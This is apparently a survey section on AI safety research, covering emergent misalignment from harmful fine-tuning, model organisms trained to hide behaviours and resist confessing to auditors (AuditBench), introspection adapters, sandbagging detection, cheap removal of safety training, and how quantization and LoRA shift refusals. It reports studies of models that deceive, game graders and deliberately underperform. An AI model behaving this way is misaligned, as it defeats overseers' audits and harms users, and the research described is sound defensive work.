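With the four GPUs that a typical academic could use in 2024, such a grid would take about 4 to 16 hours. The real time would be longer, because most of those GPUs were slower than an H100 and because generating and scoring the answers also takes time.

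The Carnegie Mellon project involved far more than 50 runs. Training one misaligned model for each of the 12 combinations on each of the three base models takes 36 runs. The group then retrained every misaligned model on safe answers from each of the 12 combinations, which adds 432 runs. At the same times per run, all 468 would take 156 to 585 GPU-hours, or at most about six days on four such GPUs.

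The task in the training data affected misalignment more than the topic did. Averaged over all 12 kinds of test prompt, OLMo-3-7B gave misaligned answers 62.7% of the time after training on harmful tutoring and 24.2% of the time after training on harmful summaries. Grouping the same models by topic gave averages between 45.5% for sport and 47.9% for finance. Misalignment was usually highest when the test used the same task as the training data.

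Part of the explanation is how much freedom a prompt allows. A question about a risky investment allows a fluent, harmful answer, while a request to summarize a passage about mathematics does not. Prompts that a language model had rated as more open in this way produced more misalignment. A low score can therefore mean that the test prompts left little opportunity for misaligned answers. Many earlier test sets contained only requests for advice, so they could not separate the effects of topic and task.

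Retraining on safe answers brought misalignment close to zero in most cases, even when the safe answers came from a different topic and task.

Askin and colleagues studied subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's flaws from harmless-looking data. They asked misaligned teachers to answer ordinary prompts, removed every answer that looked harmful, and trained students on the rest. With Llama-3.1-8B, the teachers gave misaligned answers 52.1% of the time and the students 29.8%. The students' rate rose to 41.2% when they wrote their own answers and the teacher only supplied a probability for each token. Checking the text of a training set is therefore not enough to show that it is safe.

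### How robust the effect is

In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues at the University of Maryland and Carnegie Mellon questioned whether earlier results had depended on accidental features of the data. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on harmful financial advice, then on safe advice, then on harmful advice again. They used both a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter.

At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove most of the model's misalignment, and further harmful training did not bring it back. The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. After they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could make the model misaligned again.

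This is consistent with the results from Carnegie Mellon, where the models were retrained on 4,100 safe examples instead of 40. But it means researchers have to control for length when they make claims about how few examples are needed.

The group also looked for the sharp transition that Turner and colleagues had described. If v(t) is the adapter's vector at training step t, they computed:

cosine of [v(t + 5) − v(t)] and [v(t − 5) − v(t)]

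The result is −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line and 1 if it has turned back on itself. A spike appeared around step 200 in the first round of training, but it did not coincide with the rise in misalignment, and later rounds had many peaks and troughs. The researchers concluded that these measurements did not reliably show when a model becomes misaligned.

Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment but criticized claims about how quickly it can be reversed and about its supposed internal signature. They worked mainly with one model and one dataset, so their negative results may not hold for other models or datasets.

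Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) at the University of Chicago found further evidence that the data's form matters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, they rewrote harmful medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Such format changes reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

They also showed that misalignment is partly predictable before training. For each test prompt, they measured how far the base model's hidden state was from the average for the training prompts. The greater the distance, the less harmful the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They calculated the correlations on groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each combination, so the correlation for single prompts would probably be weaker.

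Domingues and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with 104 LoRA adapters covering eight open-weight models and 13 datasets. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, and left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour, they compared its rate before training, r, with its rate afterwards, r′:

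shift = (r′ − r) ÷ (1 − r)

A rise from 10% to 40% gives a shift of 0.33, because the rate has risen a third of the way from its starting value to the worst possible value. The table shows averages over all the datasets.

| Model | Shift, all behaviours | Shift, deception | Change in general ability, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
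| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

For 12 of the 13 datasets, the group also trained controls on safe answers to the same prompts, and these controls barely changed. The effect is therefore real in most of the models, but its size varies widely and is not clearly related to the number of parameters. Some of the shift for Ministral may come from the model getting worse overall.

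The two newest models changed least, possibly because developers have learned to prevent the problem. Domingues and colleagues offer another explanation for Qwen3.8-27B. Only 16 of its 64 layers use ordinary attention, and the LoRA adapters left an important part of the other 48 untouched, so they may have had less influence on this model.

Fine-tuning on the original insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions, even though the models included two with 32B and 70B parameters. The separate tests showed a shift of 0.18 in discrimination, which a researcher using only the eight questions would have missed. Each of the 104 combinations used only one random seed, because additional seeds would have required much more GPU time, so the smaller differences between models may be due to chance.

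### AuditBench

Researchers can also use model organisms to test the people and tools that look for flaws. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering users, opposing AI regulation and being secretly loyal to a particular country. An auditor must try to identify a model's hidden behaviour without being told what it is.

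The team trained each behaviour into the model in two ways, both with rank-64 adapters. One used 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and the other used 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the models admitted what they were doing when asked, which would have made the test too easy. The researchers therefore froze the first adapter, trained a second to stop the model from confessing, and added the two together. They used two methods for this step as well, so the 14 behaviours produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

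Full copies of all 56 models at 16 bits would take 7.8 TB. A rank-64 adapter on all of this model's linear layers has about 830 million weights and takes 1.7 GB. Each of the 28 first-stage adapters can serve two models, so the whole collection would need 84 adapters, or about 140 GB, plus another 140 GB for the base model.

An AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 audited the models. In each audit, it could chat with the target model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each tool.

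| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target model continues raw text outside the usual chat format. In prefilling, the user writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. The third tool has the model write what a user might say next. All three can bring out information the model has learned to withhold in its normal role, but they helped only when a second model wrote many varied prompts and ran them all at once.

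Tools that read or change hidden states did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. Sometimes a tool produced useful evidence but the agent failed to use it, because it rarely called the tool or could not tell the evidence from noise.

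These results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the models. Text completion with a helper succeeded in more than 82% of audits of the document-trained models, but its advantage mostly disappeared on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which group is more like a model that acquires a flaw by accident, so the ranking of tools may not carry over to real audits. Allowing ten guesses also makes the success rates look better than they would in a real audit.

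### Introspection adapters

A later study used the same models to test an adapter that makes a model describe its own training. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, relied on the fact that several adapters can modify one base model at the same time. If Δᵢ is the update that gives model i its hidden behaviour and Δ is the introspection adapter's update, a layer's output is:

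h = W₀x + Δᵢx + Δx

The method works as follows:

1. Fine-tune many copies of one base model, each with a behaviour that the researchers choose and write down.
2. Load several of these models' adapters in turn, with the introspection adapter added to each. Ask each model whether it has any unusual habits.
3. Update only the introspection adapter, so that the correct description becomes more likely for every model.
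4. Collect accurate and inaccurate descriptions from models kept out of step 3, and train the adapter to prefer the accurate ones.
5. Add the finished adapter to a new fine-tuned model and ask the same questions.

The researchers made 682 training models and used 598 of them for the adapter in the main tests. Stored as full 16-bit copies of Llama 3.3 70B, all 682 would have taken up 95 TB.

With this adapter, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of audits. Shenoy and colleagues compare this with 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 58.0% for text completion with a helper, which would reduce the lead to one percentage point. More impressively, the adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models, although they had been trained differently from the models in its training set.

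The adapter also worked on some other difficult cases. Nine models had learned to answer harmful requests in code while behaving normally in plain text, and the adapter exposed the lack of refusals in seven of them. Another model had learned to exploit 52 known biases in an automated grader. Its answers disclosed two of these without the adapter and 16 with it, but never stated that its overall aim was a high grade.

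False alarms are a serious problem. Two models from an earlier exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately underperformed on tests, and ten detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. With the adapter, these models reported some kind of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of their answers, but similar models without that flaw falsely reported it in 15.8% of theirs. An auditor could use the difference as a warning sign, but a single answer would not prove that a model was deliberately underperforming.

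Shenoy and colleagues found that larger models gave better reports. On behaviours kept out of training, accuracy rose from 37.7% with a 0.6B Qwen3 model to 77.3% with the 14B version. University groups that can run only small models would therefore underestimate the method. Each adapter fits only one base model, so auditors need a new adapter and a new set of training models for each base model.

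### Who ran these experiments, and on what hardware

All the studies in this table trained LoRA adapters. The last two columns show the minimum memory for the largest model in each.

| Study | Affiliations | Largest model | Weights at 16 bits | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Askin and colleagues | Carnegie Mellon | 14B | 28 GB | 168 GB |
| Rao and colleagues | Maryland, Carnegie Mellon | 14B | 28 GB | 168 GB |
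| Drake and Eberstadt | Oxford | 32B | 64 GB | 384 GB |
| Domingues and colleagues | ETH Zürich | 70B | 140 GB | 840 GB |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Anthropic Fellows, MATS, Freiburg, Anthropic | 70B | 140 GB | 840 GB |
| Shenoy and colleagues | Anthropic Fellows, Cambridge, Anthropic | 70B | 140 GB | 840 GB |

The clearest evidence that LoRA made a difference comes from Oxford, where Drake and Eberstadt trained their 32B adapters on a single GB10, the chip in a small Nvidia desktop computer. They needed eight 80 GB H100s to fine-tune all the weights of the same model. In the Carnegie Mellon runs, a single GPU was enough for 14B models. Those runs used 16-bit weights, so this was due to LoRA rather than quantization.

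The two auditing projects depended much less on universities. Only two of AuditBench's eleven authors listed a university (Freiburg), and only one of the introspection adapters paper's seven authors did (Cambridge). Most of the others worked at Anthropic or belonged to its Fellows programme, which supports outside researchers. Although adapters greatly reduced the computation these projects needed, training hundreds of variants of a 70B model is still a lot of work for a group with four GPUs.

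Because the teams released their models, others can study them with only the memory needed for inference. Sheshadri and colleagues also released versions of their models based on Qwen3 14B, which fit on a 48 GB card without quantization.

### Lost safety training and the release of weights

In 2023, Lermen and colleagues found that they could remove a developer's safety training from a 70B model by fine-tuning it on one GPU for less than $200.

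A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights should therefore assume that some people will use the model without its safety training. The decision then depends on what the model could help those people do that they could not already do. If that is very little, losing the refusals adds little risk. But training a model to refuse is not an adequate safeguard if the model could give real help with a serious attack.

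Keeping the weights private gives a company more control, because it can screen requests, close accounts and withdraw a model. Some risk remains if customers can fine-tune the model through an API, as with the models that answered harmful requests in code. But nearly every experiment in this section needed open weights, so withholding them also hinders safety research.

Fine-tuning can also weaken safety training by accident. Domingues and colleagues note that this happens even with small amounts of harmless training data. Several groups have developed repairs for people who want to keep their model safe, but these don't stop someone who wants to remove the safety training, since that person can leave the repairs out.

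*Safe LoRA* (2024), by Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, corrects an adapter after training. It compares the weights of a safety-trained model with those of the same model before safety training. For each matrix, the difference V between the two indicates which directions the safety training used. The method builds a projection from it:

C = VVᵀ ÷ ‖V‖

Here ‖V‖ is the overall size of V. Multiplying the adapter's update by C keeps mainly the part that lies along those directions. If the projected update points in nearly the same direction as the original, the method leaves that layer unchanged. Otherwise, it replaces the original with the projected update. A stricter similarity threshold changes more layers and may remove more of what the adapter learned.

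The calculation requires no training data or further training, only a few matrix multiplications per layer. It also requires both versions of the model, which developers of open-weight models often release. Domingues and colleagues list this kind of constraint among the defences that reduce emergent misalignment but do not eliminate it.

*Q-realign* restores a fine-tuned model's safe behaviour during quantization, which many users apply before they run the model. It chooses the compressed values to restore safety as well as save memory, and it does not interfere with the fine-tuning itself. The method repaired a fine-tuned 7B model within 40 minutes on one 24 GB RTX 4090.

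## Whether findings from quantized and LoRA-trained models hold for the originals

A lab with a single 48 GB card can hold a 70B model only as a 4-bit copy and can usually fine-tune it only with LoRA. But the lab normally publishes conclusions about the original 16-bit model or about fine-tuning in general. Earlier tests showed that quantized models predict text and answer ordinary questions about as well as the originals, but those tests did not include harmful requests, which many safety studies depend on.

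### Equal averages can hide changed answers

Suppose a lab sends 1,000 harmful prompts to a model and to its 4-bit copy. The copy complies with 30 prompts that the original refused, and refuses 28 that the original complied with. If b is the number of prompts that switch to compliance, c the number that switch to refusal and n the total, then:

change in compliance rate = (b − c) ÷ n = 0.2%

share of answers changed = (b + c) ÷ n = 5.8%

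A quantized copy is a good substitute for the original model when a lab is measuring how often the model refuses. It is less reliable for studying why the original refused one particular prompt, because there is a real chance that the copy behaves differently on that prompt.

Quantization changes even more answers than this in real models. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) at the University of British Columbia tested Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B on 562 harmful requests. Each model continued a reply whose first eight tokens already complied with the request, and another language model judged whether the full reply was harmful. With 8-bit weights, only 8%, 35% and 7% of the replies, respectively, had the same text as at 16 bits. The judge's verdict changed for 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of the prompts, but the rate of harmful replies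 moved by only 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

Running the same 16-bit weights twice gave identical text, so the software did not cause these changes. Kaya's explanation is that many replies were close to the boundary between complying and refusing. A tiny change in the weights can alter one early token, and the rest of the reply follows from that token.

A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that quantization has made a model more or less safe. Researchers need to check whether the changes lean in one direction. If they do not, each change is like a coin toss, and in 58 tosses the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about √58, or 7.6. A split of 30 to 28 is a difference of 2, which is well within that range.

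### What happens to safety at 8, 4 and 3 bits

In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) compressed the 13B versions of Llama 2, Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna. The team, which included researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, Drexel University and MIT, used GPTQ and AWQ, which scales the weights before rounding to protect the most important ones. They scored the models from 0 to 100 on MMLU and on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity, privacy, fairness and ethics.

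At 8 bits, no score fell by as much as 3 points. At 4 bits, which the team tested in most detail on the Llama 2 chat model, no score fell by more than 5 points. The 7B versions of these models scored over 5 points higher than the 13B originals on three or four of the eight aspects. A 13B model at 8 bits takes up about as much memory as a 7B model at 16 bits, so a lab that wants to learn about the 13B model is better off quantizing it than switching to the smaller one.

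The 5-point limit applies only to drops in score. The chat model's ethics score, which measures how well it recognizes immoral actions, rose from 54.1 to 76.3 with 4-bit GPTQ and to 62.8 with AWQ. The 4-bit model was harder to mislead and answered more of the questions. A lab that had tested only the GPTQ copy would have overestimated the original's score by 22 points.

The scores of models quantized with GPTQ also depended on which passages it used as sample inputs. Even at 4 bits, scores for fairness, ethics and resistance to misleading examples varied by more than 5 points when Hong and colleagues repeated the quantization with different passages.

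Quantizing to 3 bits with GPTQ lowered the MMLU score by only about 8 points but the toxicity score by about 50, where a lower score means more toxic text. The model had largely stopped following instructions, including the instruction to avoid toxic content. AWQ did less damage. MMLU fell by 3 points and fairness, its worst result, by about 10.

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported much larger effects on two 7B models, Llama 2 Chat and Gemma. The original Llama model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests and the 4-bit AWQ version with 42.4%, but the researchers had made the AWQ model choose its tokens more randomly. With the same random sampling, the original complied with 29.8%, so quantization itself added 12.6 points at 4 bits and 9.3 at 8 bits.

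After QLoRA training on only ten harmless conversations, the Llama model complied with 42.3% of harmful requests at 4 bits and 41.7% at 8 bits. The number of bits made little difference, so the fine-tuning probably caused most of the loss of safety. A LoRA run on 16-bit weights would have settled this, but the comparison does not include one.

### Why a quality test is not enough

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026), an independent researcher, tested whether a lab can skip safety tests when a quantized model still writes good answers. The study covered 51 versions of six models with 1B to 7B parameters, including 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ models and a range of GGUF files. GGUF is the format used by llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers.

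Kadadekar measured text quality by how closely a model's text matched reference answers, and looked for versions whose quality stayed within 2 points of the baseline while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. Nine versions met both criteria, including seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ models. The table shows those seven.

| Model | Method | Change in quality, points | Change in refusals, points |
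|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

A second language model checked 11,470 of the judge's labels and agreed with 89.9% of them. Using its labels instead did not change which versions met the definition, so the result does not depend on the first judge being lenient. The smallest model's quality rose by more than 8 points, which is odd because rounding errors should not normally improve answers. Something else about the text may have changed, such as its length or format.

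The GGUF files did much better. With Q4_K_M, a common GGUF setting that uses between 4 and 5 bits, each of the six models' judged refusal rates stayed within 2.7 points of the baseline. The number of bits is therefore a poor predictor of whether a model will still refuse.

Kadadekar also tried to predict the dangerous cases from the opening words of refusals, which became more varied in models that refused less. This check flagged all nine dangerous versions, plus one borderline case, and rated 23 of the 45 quantized versions as low risk. It was tuned on these same models, so it may work less well on others.

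### Rounding compared with random changes

Rounding a model to 4 bits changes nearly every weight slightly. If refusals are fragile, any change of the same overall size might weaken the model's safety training. The drop in refusals would then result from the model's fragility, and the quantization method would hardly matter. Kaya tested this by comparing the real rounding errors with artificial ones of the same size.

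He first had to find an effect large enough to study. Besides the requests with a reply already started, he used 400 jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around safety training. For these, the models started their own replies. The table shows how many percentage points more often the 4-bit versions complied.

| Test | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply already started | 0.0 | +6.2 | −1.6 |
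| Jailbreak prompts | −10.3 | −2.3 | +3.8 |

Only the changes of +6.2 and −10.3 were statistically significant. For Llama, 54 answers switched to refusal and 13 to compliance, a difference of 41. Chance would typically produce a difference of about 8.

The quantized Llama model was no better at recognizing harm, and it refused harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks 5.7 percentage points more often.

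The controls for these two models all start from the rounding error E, which is the quantized weight minus the original. Suppose four weights have errors of 0.04, −0.01, 0.02 and −0.03. Kaya made three kinds of altered 16-bit model:

- The mirrored model has the opposite errors: −0.04, 0.01, −0.02 and 0.03.
- The shuffled models have the same errors in a different order, for example 0.02, −0.03, 0.04 and −0.01.
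- The random models have new, normally distributed errors with the same overall size in each row of the matrix.

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, reply started | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirrored errors | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six shuffled and random models | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The controls averaged close to zero instead of moving in the same direction as the real 4-bit version, and reversing the errors reversed the estimated effect. This suggests that the models were not simply reacting to any disturbance of this size. When Kaya scaled the errors up and down, the effect grew almost in proportion to their size. With half the real error, Llama complied 5.8 points less often, but its predictions of ordinary text hardly changed, so a perplexity test would probably have missed the difference.

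The evidence is clearer for Qwen than for Llama. The three shuffled Llama models moved by −7.3, −1.0 and −6.0 points, an average of nearly half the real effect, while the three random ones moved by +6.5, +0.3 and +0.8. Some of Llama's shift may come from the size of the errors, but six controls are too few to tell how much. A lab also should not rely on a single noisy copy, since one copy can move by about 7 points in either direction.

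The size of the Qwen effect is also uncertain. Kaya labelled 400 pairs of replies himself and estimated an increase of 19.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The automatic judge often missed harm in replies cut off at the 128-token limit.

*Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference between rounding and noise in Llama 3 8B. Storing the weights in 4 bits raised the success rate of harmful requests from 10.7% to 21.0%, and perplexity from 8.3 to 9.0. Random noise that raised perplexity further, to 10.4, increased the success rate only to 14.7%. This fits Kaya's conclusion, but it is weaker evidence because the noise was not the same size as the rounding error.

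### Hidden states in quantized models

A probing study depends on quantization preserving the model's internal states, even if the model generates no text. Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) at HSE University in Russia compared these states in *Silent Alarm*, using the two formats most relevant to university labs, LLM.int8() and NF4 with double quantization.

They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates from a hidden state which words a model is ready to use later. For each layer, they took the lens's top 100 words just before the reply began and counted how many were on a list of 170 safety words, such as words for refusal or risk. They compared these counts between 313 dangerous prompts and 320 harmless prompts that contained alarming words. A recognition score of 1 means the dangerous prompts always produced more safety words than the harmless ones, and 0.5 means no difference.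 The table shows five of the six models.

| Model | Recognition at 16, 8 and 4 bits | Harmful answers at 16, 8 and 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975, 0.976, 0.975 | 2.2%, 0.3%, 2.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.979, 0.980, 0.973 | 6.7%, 7.3%, 5.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.973, 0.974, 0.969 | 4.8%, 3.8%, 4.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.895, 0.896, 0.854 | 20.4%, 20.1%, 18.8% |
| Qwen3 4B with refusals removed | 0.593, 0.604, 0.679 | 90.4%, 89.8%, 87.5% |

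LLM.int8() left recognition almost unchanged. NF4 clearly reduced it only in the 1.7B model, and even that model did not give more harmful answers. In three Qwen models at 4 bits, words associated with compliance became more common on dangerous prompts, and Prosvirnin and colleagues therefore argue that the main danger of quantization is a greater tendency to comply. However, those models did not comply more often, and some of the words on the compliance list also appear in polite refusals.

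Someone had removed the refusals of the model in the last row by making a precise edit to its weights, and 4-bit rounding partly restored its recognition of danger. The researchers suggest that rounding blurred the edit. Rounding could also blur a flaw that a lab trains into a model organism with LoRA, if the lab merges the adapter into the 16-bit weights and then quantizes them. QLoRA avoids this as long as the adapter stays separate, at 16 bits.

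Other researchers have examined the direction in the hidden states that separates requests a model refuses from those it answers. Kadadekar found a cosine similarity above 0.97 between the original and quantized directions in every AWQ and GPTQ model tested. Kaya notes that Chhabra and Khalili (2025) had earlier found similarities above 0.99 for 8-bit and AWQ models. A direction found by probing a quantized model should therefore nearly match the one in the original. The quantized model can still behave differently, however, since refusals fell by up to 68 points in models whose direction had barely changed.

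A probe's threshold may also need adjusting for the original model. Kaya found that 4-bit rounding moved Qwen2.5-3B's hidden states along the refusal direction, in some cases without changing the model's behaviour. A probe with a fixed threshold could therefore raise more or fewer alarms on the original model than on the quantized one, even if both models separate the two groups equally well. None of these studies tested probes for truth or deception.

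### Why the studies disagree

The disagreement is clearest for Llama 3.2 3B, which Kadadekar and Kaya both quantized with the same three methods. In this table, a minus sign in the middle column means the model became less safe, but one in the last column means it complied with fewer jailbreak prompts.

| Method | Kadadekar, change in refusals | Kaya, change in compliance |
|---|---|---|
| AWQ | −22.7 | +1.0 |
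| GPTQ | −20.9 | −5.2 |
| Q4_K_M | within 2.7 either way | +2.5 |

Kadadekar's GPTQ model refused far fewer harmful requests than the original, while Kaya's complied slightly less often. The prompts explain part of the difference, since Kadadekar used direct harmful requests and Kaya used jailbreaks. The two also used different software to quantize and run the models, so the rounded weights labeled "GPTQ" differ between the two columns. If Kaya is right that the specific rounding errors matter, we have no reason to expect the two versions to behave alike. Only Q4_K_M had little effect in both studies.

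Results are most consistently good at 8 bits, where Hong and colleagues, Kaya, and Prosvirnin and colleagues all found little overall change. The 9.3-point increase that Chen and colleagues reported is an exception, and it came from unusually random sampling.

The evidence does not support a general rule about 4-bit quantization. The models in these comparisons had at most 13B parameters, so a lab with a 48 GB card could have run them all at 16 bits. The studies include no comparable test of the 33B and 70B models, which such a lab can run only after quantizing them. Larger models generally lose less quality at 4 bits, and the losses in Kadadekar's table shrink from the 1B model to the 7B one, but refusals may not follow the same pattern.

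### How LoRA differs from full fine-tuning

QLoRA's developers found that it matched 16-bit LoRA in their tests, but they did not compare it with full fine-tuning above 11B parameters. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, by researchers at Columbia University and Databricks, gives a more demanding comparison on Llama 2 7B.

The group trained the model on programming and mathematics. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of raw text. Instruction fine-tuning used question-and-answer pairs, with 73 million tokens for programming and 103 million for mathematics. The researchers put adapters on all the linear layers and tuned the learning rate separately for LoRA and full fine-tuning. The table shows the best score for each, as a percentage of programming or school mathematics problems solved.

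| Training data | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, raw text | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| Mathematics, raw text | 20.3 | 29.3 |
| Programming, questions and answers | 49.8 | 49.7 |
| Mathematics, questions and answers | 63.4 | 64.2 |

Full fine-tuning on raw text learned more than LoRA, and the gap widened as the data grew. On programming, LoRA needed 20 billion tokens to reach roughly what full fine-tuning achieved with 4 billion. With questions and answers, LoRA could match full fine-tuning, but for programming it needed a much higher rank than people usually choose. After four passes over the data, LoRA scored 35.8 at rank 16 and 41.7 at rank 64.

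LoRA also changed the model's other abilities less than full fine-tuning did. The group measured these abilities by averaging scores on three tests of common sense and school science. After training on programming questions, the fully fine-tuned model scored 41.4% and the rank-64 LoRA model scored 50.9%. After training on mathematics questions, the difference was small, with the fully fine-tuned model at 55.9% and the rank-256 LoRA model at 56.7%.

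Most safety experiments resemble the question-and-answer case but use much less data. The original work on emergent misalignment used 6,000 examples, while the programming question-and-answer set had about 110,000. LoRA also matched full fine-tuning in chat quality after training on a broad mix of conversations and other tasks, even at lower ranks. So if a LoRA-trained model picks up a flaw from a few thousand examples, there is no strong reason to suspect that LoRA's limited capacity distorted the result.

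A negative result needs more caution. If a lab trains a model with LoRA on a large collection of documents about deception and finds no change in its behaviour, the documents may be harmless, or the adapter may have been too small to learn from them.

Drake and Eberstadt's work with rank-1 adapters showed that more capacity does not always produce a stronger effect. Researchers who use only one rank cannot tell how much of their result depends on that choice.

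Two models can also perform equally well with different changes to their weights. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* reports that full fine-tuning made changes with 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA adapter. Shuttleworth and colleagues also found that the two methods leave weight matrices with different structures, but they used some of the same Llama 2 models, shared by the Columbia and Databricks group behind the first paper. The two studies therefore support each other less than they would if they had used entirely separate models.

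This difference matters most for research that examines a model's weights to find a flaw. A method could learn to recognize traces of LoRA instead of traces of the flaw, and then fail on a model whose developer had trained all the weights. Tests that use only a model's answers, like most of those in AuditBench, do not have this problem.

### Whether LoRA weakens safety training more

LoRA preserves more of a model's earlier abilities than full fine-tuning does, but in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) found that it preserved fewer refusals in models that process both images and text. The team, from the University of Edinburgh and EPFL in Switzerland, tested the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-v1.5. Its developers had fine-tuned the Vicuna chatbot on images and conversations, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning on the same data.

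The researchers gave the models harmful text-only requests and counted every answer that contained no standard refusal phrase. They then found 247 harmful examples in the training data, removed them and trained the models again.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Full fine-tuning, cleaned data | LoRA, cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, plain requests | 6.5% | 10.6% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| 7B, requests that dictate the first words of the answer | 78.3% | 82.3% | 73.3% | 76.0% |
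| 13B, plain requests | 2.1% | 4.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 13B, requests that dictate the first words of the answer | 74.2% | 82.7% | 63.5% | 63.3% |

When trained on the original data, the LoRA models answered more of the harmful requests in all four comparisons. Most of the gap disappeared after the data was cleaned. Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA learns more readily from a small number of examples, so it picked up more from the few harmful ones. The cleaned results fit this explanation, but each comparison involves only one pair of models, and differences of two or three points could easily change in another run.

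Even with cleaned data, both kinds of model answered more harmful requests than Vicuna did. LoRA did not preserve the safety training, so the finding that models trained with it forget less about common sense and science does not extend to refusals.

Chen and colleagues also found that LoRA did more damage. After training on ten harmless conversations, their 4-bit Llama model complied with 42.3% of harmful requests when the training used QLoRA, and 16.9% when it used a method that updates all the weights during quantization. But the two methods also round the weights differently, so LoRA may not be responsible for the whole gap.

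### Checks a lab can run

The most direct check on a quantized model is to repeat part of the experiment at 16 bits, using the same prompts for both versions. Pairing the answers lets the lab count the changes in each direction. When the overall change is small, the 95% margin of error is about:

margin = 2 × √(share of answers changed ÷ number of prompts)

In Kaya's test of Qwen2.5-3B, 18% of the verdicts changed when the model was quantized to 4 bits. At that rate of change, the margin of error for a measured shift is 4.2 percentage points with 400 prompts and 2.1 with 1,600. A subset of 400 prompts would therefore be enough to detect a shift of 10 points but could miss one of 3.

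Offloading lets the lab run the 16-bit model on a GPU that cannot hold all of it, by storing weights outside GPU memory and copying them in as needed. At a transfer rate of 32 GB per second, a 70B model needs at least 9.3 minutes to write 128 tokens. If the GPU answers 50 prompts at once, 400 answers of that length take about 75 minutes. Existing software may be several times slower, but the lab could still finish overnight.

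Also testing an 8-bit version shows how many answers change when the weights are only slightly different. At 70 GB, this version just fits on an 80 GB card. If the 8-bit and 16-bit results agree, the lab can run the rest of the experiment at 8 bits.

If the 4-bit result differs, matched noise can help explain why. The lab subtracts the original weights from the quantized ones, then builds mirrored, shuffled and random versions of the difference, as Kaya did. It needs several shuffled and several random versions because single copies vary so much. If most of them shift the result in the same direction as the real rounding, the behaviour is fragile and other quantized versions will probably show the same shift. If their shifts average close to zero and the mirrored version shifts the result the other way, the result is specific to those rounded weights. These altered models need no training,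 but they take up as much memory as the 16-bit original.

For LoRA, the equivalent check is to fully fine-tune a smaller model from the same family and compare it with a LoRA version trained on the same data. At 12 bytes per parameter, a 3B model needs 36 GB and fits on a 48 GB card. An 8-bit optimizer cuts the total for a 7B model to about 42 GB, which fits on an 80 GB card. The lab should tune the learning rate separately for each method, since a poor choice can make either method look worse. It should also try at least two LoRA ranks on the large model.

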